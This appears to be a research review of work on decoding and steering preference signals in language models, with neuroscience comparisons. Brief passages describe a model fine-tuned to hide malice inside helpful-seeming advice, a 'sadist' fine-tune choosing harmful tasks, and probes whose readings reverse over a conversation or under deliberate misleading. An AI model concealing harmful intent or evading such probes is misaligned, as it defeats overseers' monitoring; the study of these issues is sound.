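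A probe that fits one persona well may not transfer well to others. The slacker's probe predicted its own persona best and the others worst, while the contrarian's did the reverse. One possible reason is that the slacker's preferences depend mostly on how much effort a task takes, which is easy to read from the activations but matters less to the other personas. Training on four personas instead of one raised the average correlation on a persona left out of training from 0.49 to 0.71, with the total number of training tasks fixed at 2,000.

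The probes for different personas had dissimilar weights, with a cosine similarity that averaged 0.09 and never exceeded 0.31. Gilg and colleagues caution that probes with different weights can still read the same information. For example, if two coordinates always rise and fall together, a probe that uses only the first and one that uses only the second have a similarity of 0 but give identical scores. Still, when the researchers removed one of the five task collections and refitted the Assistant's probe, its similarity to the original was at least 0.705. Those refits shared most of their training data with the original, so higher similarity was expected, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the persona affects how the model encodes the ranking as well as the ranking itself.

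The second probe, which the team fitted after removing the first preference direction, failed on new topics. But it predicted utilities under a range of persona prompts almost as well as the first probe, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. A third probe did fairly well on personas with positive values but poorly on those that reversed the Assistant's preferences. Information about a persona's preferences therefore lies along at least two directions, and a single preference vector captures only part of it.

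### Characters created by training

Unlike a persona prompt, further training changes the weights that produce the activations. Gilg and colleagues tested eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained to have characters such as sarcastic, poetic or loving. A probe trained on the ordinary chat model did better than the baseline for all eleven. One version had learned to hide malice in seemingly helpful advice. Its utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the ordinary model's utilities and 0.25 with the probe's predictions, much like the result for Kross. The researchers used whichever layer worked best for each character, which inflates the scores somewhat.

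The Assistant's probe failed on a character created by further training. After training on 1,485 examples to make it a sadist, Qwen picked the harmful task in 78% of pairs. The Assistant's probe predicted the sadist's utilities with a correlation of −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the Assistant's with a correlation of 0.05. Each probe worked well on its own character, with correlations of 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist.

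These scores are close to zero. If the probe had just repeated the Assistant's ranking, the correlation should have been clearly negative, because the sadist roughly reversed the Assistant's order of topics. The probe's scores probably changed in the right direction, but not by enough to be useful. It is unclear whether training caused this weak result. Qwen is larger than Gemma and Llama and has a different architecture, and Gilg and colleagues suggest that larger models may keep the preferences of different personas more separate. Repeating the sadist experiment on Gemma would help to distinguish the two explanations.

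In an earlier abstract, Gilg and colleagues described the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". In the October 2026 version, they write that "some preference information transfers" across the prompted personas they tested, a more cautious claim that fits the numbers better.

### Directions that change meaning during a conversation

Even without a persona prompt, a conversation can change what a direction represents. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B yes/no questions with the answer filled in, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They fitted a linear classifier to the model's representations to separate true answers from false ones, then tested it on questions that came after various conversations.

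The classifier scored false answers higher than true ones when the user announced that it was opposite day and the conversation included two examples of reversed answers. Scores along a direction for ethical answers also reversed. The classifier may have detected which answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. The team therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the classifier had to find a direction that worked in both ordinary and opposite-day conversations.

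The new classifier still reversed on some questions. In one conversation, the model discussed whether it was conscious. In another, it praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. Scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same in both, but scores for questions about the subject of the conversation reversed. Gemma's own answers changed too, as its accuracy shows:

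| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | Not tested | 0% |

The scores seem to depend more on the role the model plays than on the subject. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The scores moved much less after a science-fiction story about a conscious language model. The changes were similar whether Gemma had written its side of the conversation or the researchers had inserted someone else's text. They were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter version.

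For a truth probe, these reversals are errors, because the facts do not change during a conversation. They show that a direction may represent something else later in a conversation even if it passed its tests at the start, including a deliberate attempt to mislead it. They don't show that the preference vector fails in long conversations, because a preference probe should reverse if the model's choices do. Gilg and colleagues tested their probe mostly with short instructions placed in the same message as the task. To extend the result to long conversations, researchers would have to measure the model's choices at several points and compare them with the probe's scores each time.

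### Whose ranking does a probe recover?

In most of this research, "the model's ranking" means the default Assistant's ranking. That ranking is fairly well defined. When Gilg and colleagues added "You are a helpful assistant" to Gemma's prompts, the resulting utilities correlated at 0.975 with those measured without it. But *The Assistant Axis* (2026) warns that models are liable to drift away from even a well-designed Assistant persona, so leaving out a persona prompt doesn't guarantee that the Assistant's ranking applies.

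The phrase could also mean a ranking that the model keeps under every persona but that the personas hide. If that ranking were the Assistant's, a probe's errors should be biased towards the Assistant's utilities whichever personas it was trained and tested on. Gilg and colleagues tested this and found that the errors resembled the mathematician's utilities slightly more than the Assistant's, with Aura's and the strategist's close behind. This counts against the Assistant's preferences being the hidden ranking, although it can't rule out some other ranking that the researchers did not measure.

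The model is better described as having a ranking for each persona than a single ranking, and it represents these rankings partly in a shared code. This resembles what Xie and Padoa-Schioppa found in the OFC, where a cell kept its role while the juice it tracked changed. Similarly, a direction in the model would indicate what the current persona prefers, whether that is a harmless story or a plan for sabotage. The resemblance is limited, because the OFC's organisation was about as consistent when the juices changed as when they stayed the same, whereas a probe loses much of its accuracy when the persona changes.

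When researchers report a ranking from a probe, they need to state the persona, the prompt and the point in the conversation at which they measured the choices. Similarly, researchers measure a monkey's relative values again in each session.

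## Does changing the decoded signal change what a model chooses?

Adding the preference vector to a task's tokens makes Gemma-3-27B choose that task almost every time. The same method has little effect on Qwen-3.5-122B, although the probe reads Qwen's ranking more accurately than Gemma's. Removing the vector from Gemma leaves nearly all its choices unchanged, so the vector does not seem necessary for Gemma to choose.

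### Steering Gemma's choices

Unlike a current in the OFC, steering can raise the value of one option and lower that of the other, because each option has its own tokens in the prompt. Gilg and colleagues did this while Gemma chose between pairs of tasks. At layer 23, they replaced each activation x in the text of the tasks with

x + cLŵ for one task and x − cLŵ for the other

where ŵ is the preference vector scaled to a length of 1, L is the average length of the activations at that layer, and c is the strength of the steering. If L were 1,000, a strength of 0.06 would add a vector of length 60 to one task and subtract it from the other.

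The team tested 150 pairs of tasks, with each pair in both orders. At a steering strength of 0.06, Gemma chose the task it was steered towards in about 99% of the trials where it made a choice. At −0.06, it chose that task about 1% of the time, which is the same result because a negative strength steers towards the other task. Since the team steered towards each task in turn, Gemma must often have chosen a task that it would normally have rejected. Steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless, even though Gemma usually ranks such tasks far apart. Steering with a random direction of the same length had no effect on which task Gemma chose.

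Gemma's activations have 5,376 coordinates. If an activation's length were spread evenly over all directions, its component along any one of them would typically be about 1.4% of the total, so a 6% change would be more than four times that size. The experiment shows that a strong push along the vector controls the choice, but it doesn't show that the usual differences between tasks along the vector are large enough to do so.

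Gilg and colleagues settled part of the setup after seeing results. They chose layer 23 from a trial with 50 pairs, using strengths up to 0.05. They extended the displayed range to 0.06 only after inspecting the results for the 150 pairs, and they call that range exploratory. Two pairs appeared in both sets, and 38 of the 150 pairs included a task from the trial. None of this is likely to explain such a large effect. In the paper's comparison of Gemma with Qwen at a strength of 0.05, Gemma's swing, the difference between positive and negative steering, is already 0.94. Much stronger steering damages the text, with only about 90% of Gemma's replies coherent at a strength of 0.10.

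The size of the effect depends heavily on the layer. The researchers repeated the experiment at 20 layers, fitting a separate probe at each. The effect was concentrated in layers 17 to 26, rising sharply from layer 17 and peaking at layer 23, and it collapsed above layer 35. The probe generalised best at layer 32, so the best layer for reading the ranking came nine layers after the best one for changing the choice.

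### Raising or lowering one task

Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect, with a swing of 0.498. When both tasks were harmless, negative steering on one could make Gemma reject it every time, but positive steering had little effect. Even when positive steering was strong, Gemma chose the steered task only about half the time, roughly as often as it would without steering.

Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already values most harmless tasks highly, so there is little room to raise their value. If so, raising a harmless task's value should work better when Gemma plays Damien Kross, the cruel persona described earlier, who dislikes such tasks. In their results it did, and the raised task won more than 70% of the time. The limit can't be a strict ceiling, because Gemma would then be indifferent between harmless tasks, but it ranks some above others.

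### Steering other personas

The vector came from choices that Gemma made as the default Assistant, but it also controlled the choices of all six prompted personas. When the team steered both tasks, the favoured task's share of choices rose on average from about 5% at a strength of −0.06 to 95% at 0.06. The rise was between 81 and 96 percentage points for every persona, whereas the probe's ability to predict the personas' rankings varied widely. Strong steering along a direction can evidently change a persona's choices even when the natural signal along that direction is a poor guide to the persona's preferences.

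Under steering, Kross chose whichever task the researchers favoured, including harmless ones that he is prompted to despise. If the vector only made the model follow its persona prompt more closely, positive steering should always have pushed him towards the harmful task. Moving the persona prompt to an earlier message made little difference. The favoured task's share then ranged from 10% to 90%, compared with 6% to 94% when the prompt and the tasks were in the same message.

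In open-ended conversation, the vector's effect did depend on the persona. The researchers asked Gemma to reflect on itself and had another model rate how evil the answers were, without telling it which answers they had steered. For Kross, a strength of 0.03 raised the average rating from 3.14 to 4.9. The default Assistant stayed near the bottom of the scale, at 1.02, at every strength, so the vector doesn't represent evil itself. The results fit the idea that it amplifies whatever the current persona favours.

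Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that the vector might instead make a task more salient. Gemma has to name the task it chooses and then complete it, so drawing its attention to a task could make it more likely to write about that task. Asking Gemma which task it would rather avoid could separate the two explanations. Gemma should then name the task less often if the vector makes it more attractive, but more often if the vector makes it more salient.

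### Making an option seem good in other models

Berg and Kaiser (2026) ran such a test on meaningless options in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. For each of seven open models, they computed a vector for valence, meaning how good or bad something is. They averaged the model's activations over passages about positive states, such as contentment and relief, and subtracted the average for negative states, such as dread and frustration. They also removed the main directions along which neutral passages varied.

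Without steering, each model then wrote short descriptions of two imaginary places with names like "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers ran the finished conversation through the model again and added the valence vector only while the model processed the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off before asking which zone the model would continue in. The words were the same in every condition, so steering could affect the choice only through the intermediate results that a model saves for earlier tokens and reuses for later ones.

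In five of the seven models, positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone and negative steering made it less likely. Random directions and directions for ordinary contrasts, such as indoor and outdoor or fast and slow, had much smaller effects. When the question was which zone to avoid, the effect reversed in all five models. Salience alone would not produce that reversal, so in these models the vector seems to mark an option as good or bad. The preference vector may do the same in Gemma, but this result doesn't establish that, because Berg and Kaiser built their vector from descriptions of feelings rather than choices.

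The signal also seems to represent the value of the option itself. In the three models tested, steering changed choices by about as much when the passages described a visit by a person called Maya as when they described the model's own visit. The signal therefore resembles an offer value signal more than a memory of a pleasant experience.

Training affected how much the signal influenced the models' choices. In OLMo-2-32B, the effect of the hidden valence was nearly absent in the base model and small after the first stage of assistant training. It emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The valence vector hardly changed direction between these stages, so a direction for good and bad existed before it had much influence on this kind of choice.

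Berg and Kaiser also cite work by Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a proprietary model, predict and causally influence its preferences.

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the model's activations varied most, without fitting it to the model's answers. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26% of the variation in the activations, and a statement's position along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's answer.

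The team steered along this direction while the model chose between two words with no meaningful context. Steering strongly affected choices between words of opposite valence, such as "correct" and "incorrect" (slope 0.795), but had no significant effect on neutral pairs, such as "apple" and "banana" (slope 0.03). The neutral pairs show that steering did not simply favour one position, though there were only 20 of them, compared with 80 valenced pairs.

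Steering along similar directions changed value judgements and sentiment ratings in all eight models tested. The evidence from value judgements is partly circular, because the researchers chose steering strengths at which the model's average answer on that task changed steadily. Sentiment and word choice are fairer tests.

Besides representing value, the direction distinguishes true statements from false ones, as Gemma's preference vector does, and steering along it changed the model's factual answers. When steered to say that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model reasoned that "i" comes before "h". Lu and colleagues therefore describe the direction as combining valence with assent. Steering along it could make a model choose "correct" by making it more inclined to agree, without making it like that option more. Choosing a word also has no consequences for the model's next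 task, whereas Gemma had to complete the task it chose.

### Why did steering fail in Qwen?

Gilg and colleagues repeated their steering experiment on Qwen-3.5-122B with ten pairs of tasks. The probe at layer 38 predicted utilities better than the Gemma probe used for steering, with a correlation of 0.946 compared with 0.874, but Qwen's swing at that layer was only 0.06, while Gemma's was 0.94. The researchers also tried five other layers, all at a strength of 0.05. The third column gives the layer at the same relative depth in Gemma.

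| Qwen layer | Depth | Equivalent Gemma layer | Swing in Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25% | 15–16 | −0.05 |
| 24 | 50% | 31 | 0.02 |
| 28 | 58% | 36 | 0.03 |
| 33 | 69% | 43 | 0.01 |
| 38 | 79% | 49 | 0.06 |
| 43 | 90% | 56 | 0.00 |

Ten pairs are too few to distinguish a swing of 0.06 from zero, but enough to rule out an effect as large as Gemma's at these layers. At layer 38, the team also raised the steering strength to values between 0.1 and 2. At a strength of 2, the added vector was twice as long as the average activation. The swing stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 across this range with no clear trend, so weak steering doesn't explain the small effect at that layer.

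Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's architecture is responsible. Qwen-3.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many specialised subnetworks. The researchers cite work reporting that adding a single direction has weaker effects in large models of this kind, and that methods that account for the routing can restore control. They draw no firm conclusion from their small pilot.

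The choice of layers is at least as plausible an explanation. Steering worked in Gemma between layers 17 and 26, or 27% to 42% of the way through the model. The equivalent layers in Qwen are roughly 13 to 20, but the scan skipped from layer 12 to layer 24. Four of the six layers tested were at depths where steering had also collapsed in Gemma, and the stronger steering was applied only at one of those four. If the Gemma experiment had tested only the same depths as the Qwen scan, it might also have looked like a failure.

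Berg and Kaiser's results support this explanation. They found no robust effect in Gemma-3-27B, although Gilg and colleagues could control its choices almost completely. Berg and Kaiser steered each model at its middle layer, which in Gemma is layer 31, outside the range that worked for the preference vector. The two studies used different vectors and tasks, however, so repeating Berg and Kaiser's experiment at Gemma's layer 23 would be a better test. The only other model in which they found no robust effect was Qwen3-32B. Neither model is a mixture-of-experts model, so steering can fail in models without that architecture.

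Testing steering at only some layers can easily give a misleading picture. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B along a direction running from pain to pleasure while the model made a decision involving both. Steering at layer 15 had a modest effect that mostly appeared when the steering was strong, and steering along the same direction at layer 13 had the opposite effect.

Lu and colleagues' results make the layer explanation less certain. Their steering worked at depths of 42% to 74% in eight models, four of them larger or smaller relatives of Qwen2.5-14B. But they steered one general judgement, whereas Gilg and colleagues had to attach different values to two stretches of text. Steering the task tokens can work only while the model is still using them to choose, so the useful layers may come earlier.

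The vector could also be the problem. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that, in three models, the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment was not the best one for steering. Qwen's preference probe may therefore read preferences accurately but give a poor direction for steering. Researchers could test all three explanations by steering Qwen at layers 13 to 20, first with the probe's weights and then with the difference between the average activations for liked and disliked tasks. If both failed, there would be a much stronger case that the architecture is the cause.

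Some readable directions may have no useful effect at any layer, because the model doesn't use them for the decision in question. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that distinguished settled gains and losses from those still open. People take different risks in these two situations, so the researchers steered along the direction while the model chose how much to bet, up to 1,000 Swiss francs. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they steered towards "settled" or towards "open", and the median change was zero. Because the average rose either way, the increase is more likely a side effect of disturbing the model than a sign that it uses the information.

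### Removing the vector from Gemma

Gilg and colleagues tested whether Gemma needs the signal by removing the preference vector from every token's activations while the model made its choices. They used the same projection as when fitting successive probes. They asked for each choice three times and recorded the most common answer.

Gemma made the same choice as before in 98% to 99% of pairs at layer 23, where steering worked best, and at layers 25 and 32. The measure could miss small changes. If Gemma's chance of choosing its usual task fell from 100% to 90%, the majority of three answers would still be the same 97% of the time. But the measure would have detected a large loss of preference. The result resembles the finding that some rats choose normally when researchers silence their OFC.

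Surprisingly, removing random directions changed more choices. Agreement with the original choices fell to between 75% and 96%. In the steering experiment, a random direction had no effect. Both results can hold because the removal experiment counted every change, while the steering experiment measured only whether choices moved towards a particular task. If a random push changed as many choices towards that task as away from it, the measured effect would be zero.

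Removing the random directions may also have changed the activations more. The researchers gave all the directions the same length, but the size of the removed part depends on how far the activation extends along each one. Suppose an activation is (100, 5). Removing the direction (0, 1) takes away a component of length 5, while removing (0.6, 0.8) takes away one of length 0.6 × 100 + 0.8 × 5 = 64. A few coordinates of a language model's activations often have very large values, and a random direction will usually overlap with them. The larger effect of random directions therefore doesn't show that they matter more for choice than the preference vector does. The comparison would be fairer if each removal changed the activation by the same amount.

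Gilg and colleagues favor the explanation that the information behind a choice is spread over many directions, so Gemma can still choose after losing one. Probes they fitted after removing the first direction still predicted many of Gemma's preferences, which supports this explanation. They also consider that removing any single direction from 5,376 dimensions may be too small a change to matter. However, removing just one random direction changed some choices, which counts against a general version of that explanation. Researchers could test whether the information is spread out by removing several preference directions together and checking whether choices change.

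Li, Chen and colleagues (*Same Outcome, Different Readout*, 2026) found a similar contrast between adding and removing a signal in Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. The model moved through a text maze where a wind would carry it to a tile that added or subtracted 15 points. In some runs, a message announced the destination three steps in advance. The researchers computed a direction as the difference between the average activations after good and bad outcomes.

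They measured how much an announcement normally changed the activations along this direction, then added the same amount in runs without an announcement. This changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while each of eight control directions changed at most 1%. Announcements of bad outcomes changed about 41% of moves, and announcements of good outcomes changed about 24%. The direction could influence behaviour, but a shift of the normal size accounted for only a small part of the announcement's effect. Gilg and colleagues could run the same check on Gemma by measuring the usual difference between liked and disliked tasks along the preference vector, then steering by that amount.

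When Li and colleagues removed the direction, the difference in behaviour between runs with good and bad announcements fell only from 0.313 to 0.303. They then trained a copy of the model to earn points in the maze. Before training, removing outcome directions at three layers reduced the effect of the announcement on the model's next move by 2%. After training, it reduced the effect by 19%, more than removing a matching amount along control directions did. Training can evidently make a model depend more on a value signal it already has. Together with Berg and Kaiser's OLMo results, this suggests that one successful or failed intervention may not be much evidence about the same model after further training.

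### Copying a choice from one prompt to another

If Gemma can choose without the preference vector, the information that determines its choice must be available elsewhere. Gilg and colleagues looked for that information with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They copied the activation at the end-of-turn token, which here comes after both tasks.

Suppose Gemma prefers writing a story to making a table. It chooses the first task when the story comes first, and the second when the researchers reverse the order. They save the end-of-turn activation from the reversed prompt and insert it into the original prompt, where the story comes first. If that activation contains the decision to take the second task, Gemma should choose the table, even though it prefers the story and the text of the prompt has not changed.

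The team tried this with all 4,950 pairs of 100 tasks, in both orders. Copying the activation at every layer flipped the choice in 57% of cases. Copying it at just one layer had almost no effect up to layer 24. The share of flipped choices rose over layers 25 to 27, stayed above half from layer 28 to layer 34, and dropped to nearly zero at layer 35.

These results suggest that Gemma processes the two tasks up to about layer 26, then gathers the result at the end-of-turn token, and has finished using it to form its answer by layer 35. Changing the task tokens can alter the choice up to about layer 26. A probe can still read Gemma's preferences accurately from the end-of-turn token well after layer 35, even though changing the activation there no longer affects the choice.

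The researchers used another 200 prompts to test what the copied activation contains. Copying it between prompts with the same two tasks in reverse order flipped about 84% of choices in this sample. It still flipped about 75% when they changed the labels from "Task A" and "Task B" to "Task 1" and "Task 2", so the activation doesn't simply store a letter. When they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, copying flipped only about 31%.

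Gilg and colleagues conclude that the activation has two parts. The first indicates a position, such as "choose the second task", and accounts for the 31% of choices that flip even when the tasks are unrelated. The other identifies the preferred task. It can work only when that task is present, so it accounts for the remaining 53 percentage points.

The evidence for a position signal is good, but the second part is harder to interpret. In the example, the copied activation comes from a prompt in which Gemma preferred the story. A signal that identified the story should therefore keep Gemma choosing it in the original prompt, not flip the choice. It could cause a flip only in pairs where Gemma's choice depends on the order of the tasks. Alternatively, the position signal may have more influence when the prompt receiving the activation has the same tasks as the prompt it came from, because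 the rest of the activation then matches its new context. Reporting results separately for pairs where Gemma's preference is consistent and pairs where it depends on task order would help distinguish these explanations.

The experiment also copied the whole activation, which contains much more than the component along the preference vector. It shows that the end-of-turn token carries a decision, but not that the decision lies along the direction the probe reads. Copying only the component along the preference vector would test that. If choices still flipped, the signal the probe reads would be part of the decision at that token; otherwise, the probe would be reading a preference that Gemma stores alongside its decision.

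## When is a decoded value a cause of the choice?

A decoded value is a cause of the choice if changing the activity that carries it would change what the agent chooses. No single experiment can establish this. The most convincing evidence would show both that natural variation in the signal predicts choices between nearly equal options and that an artificial change of the same size shifts those choices by the same amount.

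### Five conditions

Experiments on monkeys and language models test five conditions. Each supports a different part of the causal claim.

| Condition | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The readout ranks new options correctly | The activity contains information about value, or about something correlated with it | Whether the agent uses the information |
| The readout changes when preferences change | The readout does more than describe the options | Whether the signal feeds the decision or only accompanies it |
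| Fluctuations in the readout predict near-indifference choices | The signal varies with the choice even when the ranking gives no guidance | Whether something else drives both |
| Pushing the signal shifts choices as predicted | The choice responds to changes along that direction | Whether changes of the usual size matter |
| Removing the signal impairs choices | The agent needed something that the removal destroyed | Whether that something was the value signal |

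The first three conditions rely on observation, which cannot settle whether a decoded value causes the choice. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) defines X as a cause of Y if setting X from outside to different values changes the probabilities of Y. When two quantities vary together, either may cause the other, or a third may cause both. Assigning offers to trials at random can rule out most of these possibilities, because nothing in the monkey's brain then determines which offer appears. If a neuron's firing differs between offers, the offer must have caused the difference, directly or through other neurons.

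Experimenters can't randomly assign an agent's choices. Activity recorded before a choice can't be an effect of that choice, but another process could still cause both. For example, prompting a model to play a mathematician might raise a probe's score for math problems and, through a separate process, make the model choose them. The probe would then track the change in preference even though the activity it reads doesn't affect the choice.

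Changing the signal directly avoids this problem but needs its own controls. Gilg and colleagues controlled for where in the text they applied steering. They gave Gemma long business documents, some with an ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about a secret acquisition, and others with a routine detail in its place. Without steering, Gemma never raised an ethical concern about the routine versions. Negative steering on the routine detail made it report a nonexistent problem 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they applied the same steering to a neutral passage of similar length. A general disturbance of the model would not explain that difference.

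### Control tasks for probes

A probe may rank options correctly because it is flexible enough to fit almost any ranking. A control task tests for this by replacing the real utilities with random ones and fitting the same kind of probe. If the probe does nearly as well on the random utilities, its success on the real ones is weak evidence of how the model represents value.

The random utilities have to match the kind of test. A suitable control for Mazeika and colleagues' probes would assign each of the 500 outcomes a random utility and generate comparisons from those utilities. If a probe still predicted held-out comparisons, it would be because the same outcomes appeared in its training data. Its predictions would be at chance for outcomes that did not appear there.

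A control for Gilg and colleagues' probe could give all tasks on the same topic the same random utility, with a separate random draw for each of the 14 topics. Suppose the control probe had a correlation of 0.80 on new tasks from familiar topics, compared with 0.87 for the real probe. Most of the real probe's success on those tasks could then come from recognising topics. On unseen topics, the control probe should score about zero on average, because each topic's random utility is unrelated to the others.

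Neurons' firing rates and an animal's choices can both drift slowly over a recording session, which can produce a correlation between them even if neither affects the other. To control for this, researchers can pair the activity from one session with the choices from another. This keeps the slow trends but breaks any real connection between activity and choice.

### Decoder weights and signal patterns

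Even a perfect decoder may point in a different direction from the signal it reads. Suppose two units have activity (v + n, n), where v is the value of an option and n is noise that affects both units. A decoder with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second unit from the first and recovers v exactly. The second unit carries no information about value, but the decoder gives it as much weight as the first in order to cancel the noise.

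Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use the same example, with a heartbeat as the noise that obscures a brain signal. They distinguish a decoder's weights from the signal's activation pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. The pattern a can be calculated from the weights w and the covariance matrix C of the activity:

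a ∝ Cw

If v and n are independent and each have variance 1, the rows of C are (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying C by (1, −1) gives (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), so the signal is entirely in the first unit.

A channel without any signal can even get the largest weight. In another of their examples, two experimental conditions differ only in the first of two channels. On its own, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first and reaches a correlation of 0.92.

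A decoder can also make the opposite error and ignore activity that the choice depends on. Weichwald and colleagues describe a chain in which a stimulus affects one brain signal and that signal affects a second. Once a decoder has the first signal, the second adds no information about the stimulus, so an ideal decoder gives it no weight. The decoder will read value well but ignore the second signal, even if the agent's choice depends on it.

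### What steering and removal do in the example

An experimenter removes the decoder's direction from the two units by subtracting v/2 from the first and adding v/2 to the second. Both units then equal v/2 + n. The original decoder now returns zero, but a later stage can still read value from either unit, with more noise.

The effect on the choice depends on how the later stage combines the two units. The table compares the decoder direction (1, −1) with the signal pattern (1, 0).

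| Later stage uses | Normal input | Change from adding (1, −1) | Input after removing (1, −1) | Change from adding (1, 0) | Input after removing (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | v + n | +1 | v/2 + n | +1 | 0 |
| Sum of the units | v + 2n | 0 | v + 2n | +1 | n |
| Difference | v | +2 | 0 | +1 | −n |

The decoder reads value perfectly in all three cases. If the later stage uses the difference, steering along the decoder direction changes the choice, and removing that direction destroys the signal. If the later stage uses the sum, neither intervention has any effect, even though v still influences the choice. An experimenter who relied on these interventions would then wrongly conclude that the agent ignores value.

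In every row, adding the pattern works and removing it eliminates v. More generally, if a researcher removes the direction given by the covariance between each coordinate and value, no weighted sum of the remaining activity correlates with value in the dataset used to compute the covariance. A nonlinear readout, or one that uses other tokens or layers, might still recover value.

Gemma makes nearly all the same choices without the preference vector, but Gilg and colleagues removed the probe's weights, not the signal pattern, so they may have left much of the value signal in place. The success of probes fitted after the removal is also weaker evidence for separate value signals than it seems. In the two-unit example, a new decoder fitted after the removal has a correlation of 0.45 with value, although there was only one value signal. Removing the pattern from Gemma's activations would be a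 more demanding test.

### Do probing and steering favour the same directions?

In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker tested this question directly with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Their main experiments used two concepts: whether an answer to a question was true, and whether a restaurant or other business review was positive. They compared a range of directions

w ∝ (C + λI)⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the difference between the average activations for the two classes, C is the covariance of the activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the formula gives a direction that cancels noise, like the decoder weights above. As λ grows, the direction approaches Δ, which corresponds to the signal pattern. In the two-unit example, with a noise variance of 1, the direction is proportional to (1 + λ, −1). It is (1, −1) as λ approaches 0, (2, −1) at 1 and (10, −1) at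 9.

To compare the directions fairly, the researchers adjusted the strength of each one until they all changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same amount. Otherwise, a direction could seem more effective just because it disturbed the model more.

The best direction for probing differed from the best direction for steering in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. The best probes had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference Δ. Steering worked best with directions closer to Δ. For truthfulness, the best probing direction shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as Δ did.

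The direction's weak alignment with Δ explains much of this. Near the best setting for probing, their cosine similarity was only 0.25 to 0.46. Pushing along the direction disturbed neutral text less, so the researchers could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, but the stronger push did not make up for the weak alignment.

The sentiment results were less clear at first. The best probe steered about as well as Δ (99% to 111% of its effect), and an intermediate direction did 27% to 56% better. However, the probe had used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and a short ending. When the researchers used the same text for both, a direction close to the best probe had only 22% to 54% of Δ's effect. The intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. There is therefore stronger evidence that the best directions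 for probing and steering differ than there is for any estimate of which direction steers best.

Gemma provided the clearest example of a direction that works for steering but makes a poor probe. The mean difference had an AUC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, not far above chance, yet steering along it changed the model's behaviour on both. A direction can therefore affect behaviour even if it decodes poorly, and accurate decoding does not guarantee that steering will work.

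For truthfulness and sentiment, the study measured changes in the relative probability of answers, not whether the model gave a different answer. The researchers also steered the models towards "unknown" along the mean difference, which did change what they wrote. On questions where their wrong answers varied between attempts, the models said they did not know 18 to 44 percentage points more often. None of the experiments tested preferences between options, but the method would be easy to apply to preference probes. The α penalty in ridge regression has the same effect as λ. As α grows, the weights move away from the direction that best cancels noise and towards the signal pattern. Gilg and colleagues chose α to maximise predictive accuracy. Refitting Qwen's probe with a much larger α and steering again would test whether the direction was part of why steering failed.

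### Pushes outside the normal range

Successful steering can be misleading if it creates activity that never occurs in normal use. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested steering at different strengths in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used pairs of answers that differed in a target concept, such as a positive and a negative review of the same restaurant. At each strength, they measured how much the model favoured one answer over the other and how likely it was to give either one. The second measure falls when the model becomes incoherent or stops following the request.

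With weak steering, the log-odds of the favoured answer rose in proportion to steering strength, but the rise then slowed and levelled off. The probability of giving either answer was highest near zero steering and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction.

Xu, Wu and colleagues explain this by assuming that the activations produced by ordinary text occupy a limited region of activation space, and that later layers can't reliably interpret activations far outside it. They model the log-odds as

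(βₕ + βₘm)D(m) + b

where m is the steering strength, βₕ reflects the model's preference before steering, βₘ measures how well the steering direction matches the concept, and b is a constant. D(m) is close to 1 near the normal region and falls as steering moves the activation away from it.

In a simple version, βₕ and b are 0, βₘ is 1 and D(m) is 1/√(1 + m²/100). A strength of 2 then changes the log-odds by 1.96, close to the 2 it would be if D stayed at 1. A strength of 10 changes them by 7.1 and a strength of 100 by only 9.95, because D falls from 0.71 to 0.10 between those strengths.

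Curves of this kind accounted for more than 95% of the variation in most of the experiments. That is weaker support for the explanation than it sounds, because the formula has several adjustable constants and the team assumed the normal region rather than measuring it. The practical lesson holds even if the explanation is wrong, because the measurements show that strong steering has different effects from weak steering.

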